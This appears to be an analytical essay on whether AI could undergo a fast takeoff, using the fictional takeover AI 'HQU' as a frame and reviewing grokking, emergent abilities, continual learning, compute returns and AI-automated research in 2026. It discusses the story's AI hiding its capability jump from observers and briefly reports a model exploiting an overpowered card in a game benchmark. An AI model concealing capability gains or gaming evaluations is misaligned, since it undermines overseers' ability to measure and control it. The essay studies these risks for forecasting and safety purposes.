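nostalgebraist was right that training can teach a network to look ahead, and LGS was right that the MuZero paper didn't show it. How far these networks can look ahead is a separate matter. A network with a fixed number of layers has only so many steps in which to follow a line of play, whereas a hand-written search can run for as long as the clock allows. Language models get around this limit by writing out a chain of reasoning, with each new token giving the network another pass. For the story, all this makes MuZero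 a reasonable example of what gradient descent might produce, even though the page Branwen linked to didn't prove it.

### The evolution analogy

If gradient descent can produce inner learners, one of them might suddenly overtake gradient descent itself, as human learning overtook natural selection. Pope denies that this follows, because he thinks the human jump came from culture, which preserved learning that had always been lost when people died. Brains had been improving smoothly for a long time before that. AI training already stores what it learns in the model's parameters, so it has no comparable loss to eliminate.

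Companies usually train each new flagship model from scratch, which wastes some of what earlier models learned. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this hardly matters, because each generation uses so much more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on of the newest model's compute, or about 11%. Recovering everything they learned would gain a few weeks of progress.

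Pope also argues that humans became general by adding to what the next generation could learn from, including through science, and not through a small change in the brain that suddenly made them good at everything. He likewise expects an AI to gain broad new abilities only when its training data becomes broader. If a fast takeoff comes from AI that does AI research or runs its own biology experiments, he expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump in ability and easier to manage, because weak versions of both kinds of AI already exist and people can experiment on them.

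Byrnes took up the argument in a 2025 essay, writing that culture can pass on only what somebody has worked out. Humans had no outside teacher, so they had to judge for themselves which new ideas made sense. Byrnes calls this ability autonomous learning and thinks that language models, which mostly imitate, have little of it. An AI that had it could go far beyond its training data.

Pope argues convincingly about where a jump would not come from. But the argument doesn't rule out the system Byrnes has in mind, and Pope's own example of an AI that runs its own experiments is not very different from that system. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are mixed evidence for Byrnes. They went beyond the training data, but the models could get feedback from a proof checker or a mathematician on which ideas worked.

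Pope's premise also fits deployed models less well than it fits training. Whatever a model learns in its context normally disappears when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company spends ten times as much compute running a model as it spent training it, and that the model learns equally much per unit of compute in both cases. Keeping everything the model learned while running would then be like having 11 times the training compute, which is about one year's growth in effective compute on the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. That would be a substantial gain, but far smaller than the billionfold difference between brain updates and evolutionary steps.

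The estimate could be too low, because experience at work includes information that no web page has, such as why a particular customer always rejects the first draft. It could also be too high, because a model would learn much the same thing from many of its conversations. Companies already recover some of this learning by training later models on records of earlier models' work.

### Learning that lasts

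The ability to keep improving from experience without losing earlier skills is called continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes it as a repeated update to two things: the model's parameters, and any information that the surrounding software keeps outside the model. For a model with frozen parameters, only the second can change. The main methods differ in where they store what the model learns:

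| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The model's internal activity | Until the text leaves the context |
| Notes and memory files | Text outside the model | As long as the files exist and the model consults them |
| Test-time training | Some parameters, adjusted while the model handles an input | Often only until the next input |
| Further training | Many or all parameters | Until later training overwrites it |

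A high score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, because a strong model might do well on every task without help from the earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement the experience had provided:

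gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the names and formats change. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had a gain of 25.4% across six kinds of task. The same model had a gain of 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, had a gain of 8.6% and cost the most. Models often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

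The obscure board game Earthborne Rangers tests learning over a longer period, since one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up a player's cards. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, while random play results in about 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1, and practice didn't reduce this. They also tried few of the available decks, although most of their playthroughs didn't count towards the score.

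That result was out of date within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI has since banned the card. Newer models took better notes, with no change to how they store what they learn, so more training of the usual kind improved the inner loop. However, going from 10 to 18 playthroughs had added little before Epoch AI dropped the longer runs in September, whereas people can keep improving at a game like this for dozens of playthroughs.

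The quality of the notes also mattered in *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen parameters. The language model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of single attempts without a memory, 10.3% with notes on its own experience and 17.0% after instruction. With notes that the stronger Claude Sonnet had collected, it succeeded in 28.9%. Sonnet may have had more to write down because it solved more of the tasks, but Mistral Large could still use much better notes than it could write itself.

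*Continual Learning Exam* tests AI systems on 120 tasks that experts wrote to represent ordinary professional work. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback after a failure, with one chance to revise, raised the median system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points. These scores depend on both learning and general ability, so they show how far the systems are from mastering such work but not how much of the shortfall comes from poor learning.

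Changing the parameters is the obvious alternative to notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model with 8 billion parameters as it moves through three unrelated subjects: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its parameters. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. A method that trains the model while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour learned more slowly, but it was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level. It was also slow to replace outdated facts, and reinforcement learning did this better.

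The study also tested a form of test-time training, which moves gradient descent into the inner loop. While processing an input, the model slightly updates some of its parameters using a training signal from that input. This didn't help the model learn the new subjects, but the version tested discards its updates after every input, so it could hardly have accumulated anything. A version that kept them would be a fairer test, though it would risk overwriting older skills.

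Some evidence suggests that lasting updates can work on a small scale. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated a model's parameters while it was in use, repeatedly training it on stored records of its earlier attempts. The updated model forgot less than one that relied on its context, and what it had learned helped more with later situations. They tested this on a single adversarial task. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls networks' tendency to forget old skills "totally curable" with a modified form of backpropagation. He also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has a stake in being right. If he is right, continual learning requires a change to gradient training but not an evolutionary search.

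Solving continual learning would give people less warning, because many methods for testing a model and making it safe rely on the model staying the same after release, as the 2025 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out.

A takeoff may not have to wait for models that can learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck and expected it to last for more than a few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that this lack makes models less productive. Yet eleven days earlier, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He expects models to become excellent at AI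 research first, because so many of its results are easy to check. They could then work on the problem of continual learning.

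## Whether scaling produces sudden jumps

In the story, HQU becomes far more capable overnight, during a single training run. If ordinary gradient training can produce gains like that, an unusual optimiser isn't necessary to explain the speed of the takeoff. Grokking and the "emergent abilities" of large language models are two possible examples of such gains. A takeoff could also be fast without any jump if each increase in compute moved AI a long way through the range of human ability.

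### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI discovered grokking in a tiny transformer with about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). The task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96 as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible questions, with answers, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4.

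Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly, but it still did no better than chance on questions it hadn't been trained on. Little changed until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, it also answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly.

The rise looks sudden in the published graph partly because the time axis is logarithmic. It apparently took hundreds of thousands of steps, far longer than memorising the training questions had. For this experiment, the researchers also left out weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, to show how late the improvement can come.

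The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30% of the examples, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the network improved on training examples and unseen examples at about the same time.

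Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a race between memorising and finding the general rule. They timed memorisation separately by giving networks random answers, which have no rule to find. The time depended on f, the information in the answers divided by the amount the network can store:

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

A network that needs half its capacity to store the answers takes about 3,100 passes to memorise them. A network five times as large needs a tenth of its capacity and takes about 37 passes. Small networks therefore tend to learn the rule before they can memorise the answers, so there is no delay, while large networks memorise first. Song and Ye also predicted from their fitted curves that with enough questions, no size of network would grok consistently. On the larger problems they tried, they found no size at which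 all ten runs showed a delay.

Another explanation for the delay is the overall size of the parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that training error stays low over a wide range of sizes, but error on new examples is low only in a narrower range. A network that starts with large parameters can fit its training data long before its parameters reach the narrower range. With this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) mentions a technique that makes grokking happen more than 50 times sooner by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cautions that similar curves can have different causes. Still, in these small experiments, the delay depends largely on choices that engineers can change.

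### Grokking in language models

Companies pretrain language models on enormous amounts of text, most of which a model sees about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise everything before it generalises. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved stages of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found no point at which it grokked as a whole. They did find smaller delays, in which the error on some groups of training text levelled off well before the model improved on related test questions. The delays were longer for harder text.

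In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each saved version before testing it, so fine-tuning may have caused some of the improvement. Their own experiment tested models with 35 to 130 million parameters on five patterns of English grammar. The models usually reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on other examples. However, the researchers chose patterns for which a delay would be measurable, and a model could have learned the same rule from different phrases.

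In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a model probably has to memorise some facts before it can generalise from them, so ordinary learning will often look like grokking. The evidence from language models fits many small delays between memorising and generalising, at different times, rather than one sudden change.

### Why the story uses grokking

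*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* suggests an answer to nostalgebraist's question of why HQU groks, when other kinds of sudden gain don't require a model to memorise its training data first. HQU makes its leap at 3 a.m. on tasks where its training error is already zero, so the error can't fall any further to reveal the change. In the story, the graphs also average over so many tasks that even someone watching would have seen only a small bump.

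Real networks have also improved in ways the usual tests missed. Communications of the ACM reports that grokking had not appeared on standard image tests, so researchers looked for it with images they had subtly altered to confuse the network.

Grokking also lets a small model improve greatly and suddenly. An ability that appears only in larger models would need a larger training run, and the story's laws require a month's notice for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days (about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a fifth of GPT-4's training compute). HQU stays below that threshold, and it can grok by training for longer.

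These reasons help explain the choice of grokking, but they are less convincing as a justification for it. HQU's designers chose a vast and varied set of training tasks partly so that memorisation would fail, and grokking is least likely under those conditions. Averaging alone could also have hidden the leap in the story. If one task in 10,000 depended on the new skill, going from complete failure to complete success on it would raise the average score by only 0.01 percentage points. nostalgebraist was right that another kind of sudden gain would have worked as well.

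Branwen returned to the subject in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he began in 2024. He thinks grokking in the original sense would take an infeasible amount of compute for a full-size language model, which would have to memorise all its training text and then keep training for much longer. He also notes that many of the known abrupt changes in language-model training barely affect the overall error.

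He proposes another way to provoke a similar leap. Developers would train a network with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, alternating between large and small training steps to keep moving the network away from solutions based on memorisation. One pass over that text would take about 8 × 10²² operations by a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), so GPT-4's training compute would be enough for about 250 passes. If it worked, the method would also help with the shortage of text, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as one reason for interest in grokking.

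This would still be gradient descent, and it is probably the closest gradient-trained equivalent of HQU's unexpected leap. Goedecke writes that the run would look like a failure until it succeeded. But there is little evidence that it would succeed. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train good models on very little text, has run for four years without producing such a leap, though its models may be far too small. Branwen himself rates the idea "unlikely".

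### Emergent abilities

Grokking happens within one training run, whereas claims about emergence compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the 2022 paper documented over 100 such abilities. One was arithmetic from a few examples, which appeared at about 2.3 × 10²² operations of training compute.

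In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Some invented figures show how. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves a model's chance of making a mistake at each step of a task, and that one mistake ruins the result:

| Compute | Error per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
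|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 5.6% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 26% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 73% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 85% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 92% | 46% |

The error per step falls steadily, but someone who tests only the 100-step task sees no progress for a long time and then a new ability. A strict pass mark can make the change sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case where a hidden score rises smoothly with scale while the reported result flips from 0 to 1.

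This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could have seen an ability coming, since a developer who measured errors per step would have. It is less reassuring about consequences, because real tasks are often all or nothing too. An attempt to break into a computer, for example, either works or fails. Even so, going from 0.2% to 46% in the table takes a thousand times more compute, which is three years of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

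Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that models began to improve on some tasks only after their pretraining error had fallen below a certain point, even on continuous measures. They therefore define emergence by a model's pretraining error rather than its size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models.

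Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training the same model from different random starting points can produce two groups, one that has an ability and one that lacks it. Averaging the results over many runs makes the ability seem to arrive gradually. These differences between runs resemble the variation that the reviewer complains about in Branwen's story, and gradient training produces them without evolutionary search.

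Other researchers doubt that there are many separate abilities to explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent jumps to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On that view, a model that gets better at following examples will suddenly pass many tests at once. The jumps that these objections don't explain are in particular skills or internal measures, and none comes close to HQU's sudden improvement at nearly everything.

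### Speed through the human range

AlphaGo Zero's climb past the best human players shows that progress can be fast without a sudden jump. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 2400 to about 4000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt tries to measure this kind of progress in standard deviations of human ability. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. Someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession.

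Greenblatt estimates that AlphaGo Zero gained about 1.9 standard deviations in those 25 hours, while its total training compute rose 2.7-fold. That is a little over 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. He settles on 2 to 4, partly because the larger final version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. The gain might be closer to 1 without AlphaGo Zero's search through possible moves during play.

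For language models, he compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. GPT-4's lead ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. The five results he lists average 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.8 to 1.2 per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat its predecessor by about 1 standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, with perhaps ten times as much reinforcement learning each time. One reader objected that total compute grew less than tenfold each time, which would make the gain per tenfold increase larger.

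Greenblatt's best guess for the period after AI matches top researchers is about 1.2, with very wide error bars. He assumes some of the extra effective compute goes into running more and faster copies of the AI. He thinks using all of it to make the AI more capable would raise the figure only to 1.3 or 1.4.

Greenblatt also looks at human brains. A brain 12% larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase takes about 20 such steps, which would add 6 standard deviations. Other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to training compute lower the estimate to as little as 2 standard deviations. He gives more weight to the record of past AI models because he expects automated AI research to continue that trend, at least at first.

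Suppose an AI has to climb 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled human (2 above the median) to well beyond the best one (7.5 above it). The compute required is 10^(5.5/r) times the starting amount, where r is the return per tenfold increase:

| Return per tenfold increase | Basis | Compute needed | Time if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past language models | 320,000 times | 5.5 years |
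| 1.2 | Greenblatt's guess for language models | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |
| 2 | Low estimate for Go | 560 times | 2.8 years |
| 4 | High estimate for Go | 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 6 | High estimate from brains | 8 times | 11 months |

The return matters more than the choice of optimiser because it applies to every tenfold increase in compute, while a more efficient optimiser helps only once. At a return of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, an optimiser that needed a tenth of the compute would add 1.2 standard deviations and save one year out of 4.6. Raising the return to 4 would save more than three years. Evolution strategies usually need more compute than gradient descent, so they would slow progress unless they also raised the return, and nobody has shown that they do. A learning algorithm closer to the brain's might raise it, which would strengthen Byrnes's case for a sharp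 takeoff.

A high return would also make spare compute more dangerous. In the earlier example of a three-year stall, a new method began with about 53 times as much compute as the last useful language model. That increase would add about 2 standard deviations at a return of 1.2 and nearly 7 at a return of 4, which is enough for the whole climb at once.

Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that the return will rise to between 4 and 6 when AI reaches human level. If it does, he expects AI to pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, rather than days. In the table, even a return of 6 gives about 11 months at the present growth rate, so a passage of weeks would also require a store of unused chips or much faster research. He calls the analysis speculative. Nobody is 7.5 standard deviations above the median in a profession, so the top of the scale is extrapolation, and in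 some fields that much ability might bring little practical benefit.

### Whether any release in 2026 broke the trend

Independent tests don't show any single model clearly breaking from the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 raised METR's longest time horizon from about five hours to about 12 in two months, while the trend of tenfold growth a year would have raised it to only about seven. But METR's estimate was so uncertain that the model could have been on trend or far above it.

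METR's test then became too easy. By May it could hardly have been used to distinguish a 30-hour model from a 100-hour one, so a large jump over the summer might have gone unmeasured. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled for Anthropic's models, but this is evidence of a steeper trend over many months rather than of one exceptional release.

The best candidate for a sudden jump is GPT-6 Astra's result on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where leading models' scores rose from below 1% to at least 62.7%. Scores like these can rise suddenly while the underlying skill improves steadily, as in the 100-step example, and comparing only two dates leaves out the models released in between. The gain was also narrow, since models still did badly on METR's tests of judgment two months later.

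## Whether current models can find the better method themselves

Ordinary language models could set off a fast takeoff without becoming superintelligent, if they automated AI research and that research found whatever they lack. Greenblatt's estimates allow a substantial chance of this, since he thinks language models are much more likely to automate AI research than to be the main route to superintelligence. If this happened, Branwen would be right about how far scaled-up training can go, and Byrnes would be right that something else is needed. The takeoff's speed would depend on how much AI accelerates research, and on how much of the research consists of experiments and training runs that more thinking can't shorten.

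### When research speeds itself up

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one such company's chips could run AI equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Each software improvement would let the company run more of them, but would also leave fewer easy ideas to find.

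A number called r measures which effect wins. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from a given set of chips.) Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. So

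time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.5, the work grows 1.59-fold while the workforce doubles, and each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the work grows 2.38-fold and each doubling takes 19% longer. Here are both cases, and the threshold between them, with an invented four months for the first doubling:

| r | 1st doubling | 4th | 7th | 10th | All ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
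|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 6.7 months | 11 months | 19 months | 8 years |

AI does all the research in the bottom row too, and progress still slows down. All three rows start at the same pace, so an observer couldn't tell from the first doubling which row the world was in.

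Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research to estimate central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. But the data are limited, and r could fall as software approaches whatever limit exists.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because they usually assume AI that does research as well as a person and then becomes cheaper to run. He regards the result as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. A new paradigm would be a large gain in intelligence, and a smooth curve fitted to past progress can't predict when one will arrive.

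### If thinking cannot replace experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give two conditions for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. AI labour must be able to substitute for experimental compute, and the AI must improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. The second condition is equivalent to r being above 1.

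Economists measure substitution with a number called the elasticity, σ. Above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better choice of what to test. Below 1, it can do so only up to a point. The table below uses their formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, to show how much effective research a company gets from more AI researchers if its chips stay the same:

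| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | 250,000 times |

In the top row, research can at most double, so the feedback loop soon stops. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, and in that case human researchers would produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. In the middle row, an explosion is still possible, but r has to exceed 2 instead of 1, because doubling the workforce increases research by only 41%. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below 2 if they measure the return on labour and compute together.

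Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But leading models also grew, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity came out at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

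The two results differ sharply, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but a company that also uses them to build a stronger flagship model then has to run its experiments on correspondingly stronger models.

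Whether current models can find the better method depends most on how much a small experiment reveals about a large model. An automated researcher restricted to small tests could easily miss an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be far easier to test, since by his estimates a company could train a thousand versions with the compute used to train GPT-4. A shortage of compute might therefore slow the improvement of language models but hardly slow the search for their replacement, if the replacement needs as little compute as Byrnes believes.

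Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a related limit, in which every test takes a fixed time and intelligence helps only in choosing what to test. Suppose one researcher picks the best available idea 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, while a superintelligence picks it 90% of the time. However rare good ideas are, the superintelligence finds them at most nine times as fast. This limit depends on the 10% figure, and human researchers looking for a new paradigm may do much worse. If they picked the right idea once in 1,000 attempts, the superintelligence could be up to 900 times as fast. The model also leaves out parallel tests and assumes someone has already listed the ideas.

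### The time lost to retraining

A better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it, and Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. In the earlier case where r is 1.5, the last three doublings together take less than two months, which is impossible if every doubling requires a new three-month run.

Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date, as the simple equations predict, only if the time per generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes a fixed three months, there are only four in a year, however large each gain is. But if those four brought gains of 2, 4, 16 and 256 times, the total gain after a year would be about 33,000 times. The time needed for retraining therefore makes a takeoff within days very unlikely, but one within months is still possible.

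Developers can also shorten training runs. If a company's last run took three months, a fourfold gain in efficiency would let it repeat that run in about three weeks, train a model with twice the effective compute in six weeks, or train one with four times as much in the full three months. It could also skip pretraining and improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning or better tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

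A new paradigm might remove the delay. Byrnes expects his algorithm to train in a couple of weeks, and a system that keeps learning while it runs could use what it discovers without retraining. Progress could then be slowest just before the new paradigm is discovered and much faster afterward.

### What automated searches have found

The best-known automated search is AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. In each round, a language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes. The system then scores the results and keeps a varied set of good versions for the next round.

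AlphaEvolve sped up one of the matrix calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1% (the figure Whitfill and Wu cite). If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

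So AI researchers do use evolutionary search, but alongside gradient descent. Gradient descent trains the model that proposes changes, and evolutionary search selects which proposals to build on. This is a more plausible version of the story's auto-ML experiment than an evolution strategy, because the changes are informed guesses.

Later systems applied the idea to AI itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project from Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, let a programming agent rewrite its own code and kept an archive of the variants. The agent's success rate on a test of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model never changed, so the gain came from better tools and a better workflow. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent work for about two days on improving the training of nanochat, a small language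 model. It found about 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. That is more than a month of ordinary progress, although a small model that few people have tuned has more easy improvements left to find.

Researchers have also searched for learning rules. In an early example from 2016, which Ord mentions, they trained a neural network to update another network's parameters. The trained network beat standard optimisers on problems similar to those it was trained on. In 2023 a team at Google used evolutionary search over short programs to find an optimiser called Lion. Lion cut the compute needed to pretrain one kind of image model by up to a factor of five, but on language models it did about as well as Adam or somewhat better.

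The most impressive example is DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in 2025. Many agents played games while an outer loop adjusted the rule they learned by, and the resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on the standard set of Atari games. It also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it. The outer loop used gradient descent, so gradient descent has already found a better learning rule than people had, at least for games. As with AutoML-Zero, people still chose the system's general form and the tasks.

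These discoveries show that machines can improve parts of the method when a computer can score each attempt quickly, but none of them replaces the large language model. A new paradigm is harder to score because its early versions may do worse than a well-tuned transformer on every test anyone thinks to run.

Routine research has changed more. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

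### How fast research was moving in late 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best outside evidence that the feedback loop has begun. Lorica reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the estimate, reviewing data on performance, training compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

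The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

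Part of the acceleration may instead come from reasoning models, which people devised. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. Their effect could fade once companies can no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly. Data from unreleased models make this explanation less convincing for recent months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos was released, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

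Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour. If the supply of chips doesn't speed up, the whole acceleration has to come from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress would have to be 3.2 times as fast on the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, while Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, so labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she puts the required increase today at around ten times. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, though such reports can count code that nobody would have written without AI.

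Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if the elasticity is 1, as she assumes for experiments, and the number of chips is fixed, the loop becomes explosive only if r is above 2. Below that, AI could make progress permanently faster without an explosion. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

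Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the earlier assessment concerns a single model.

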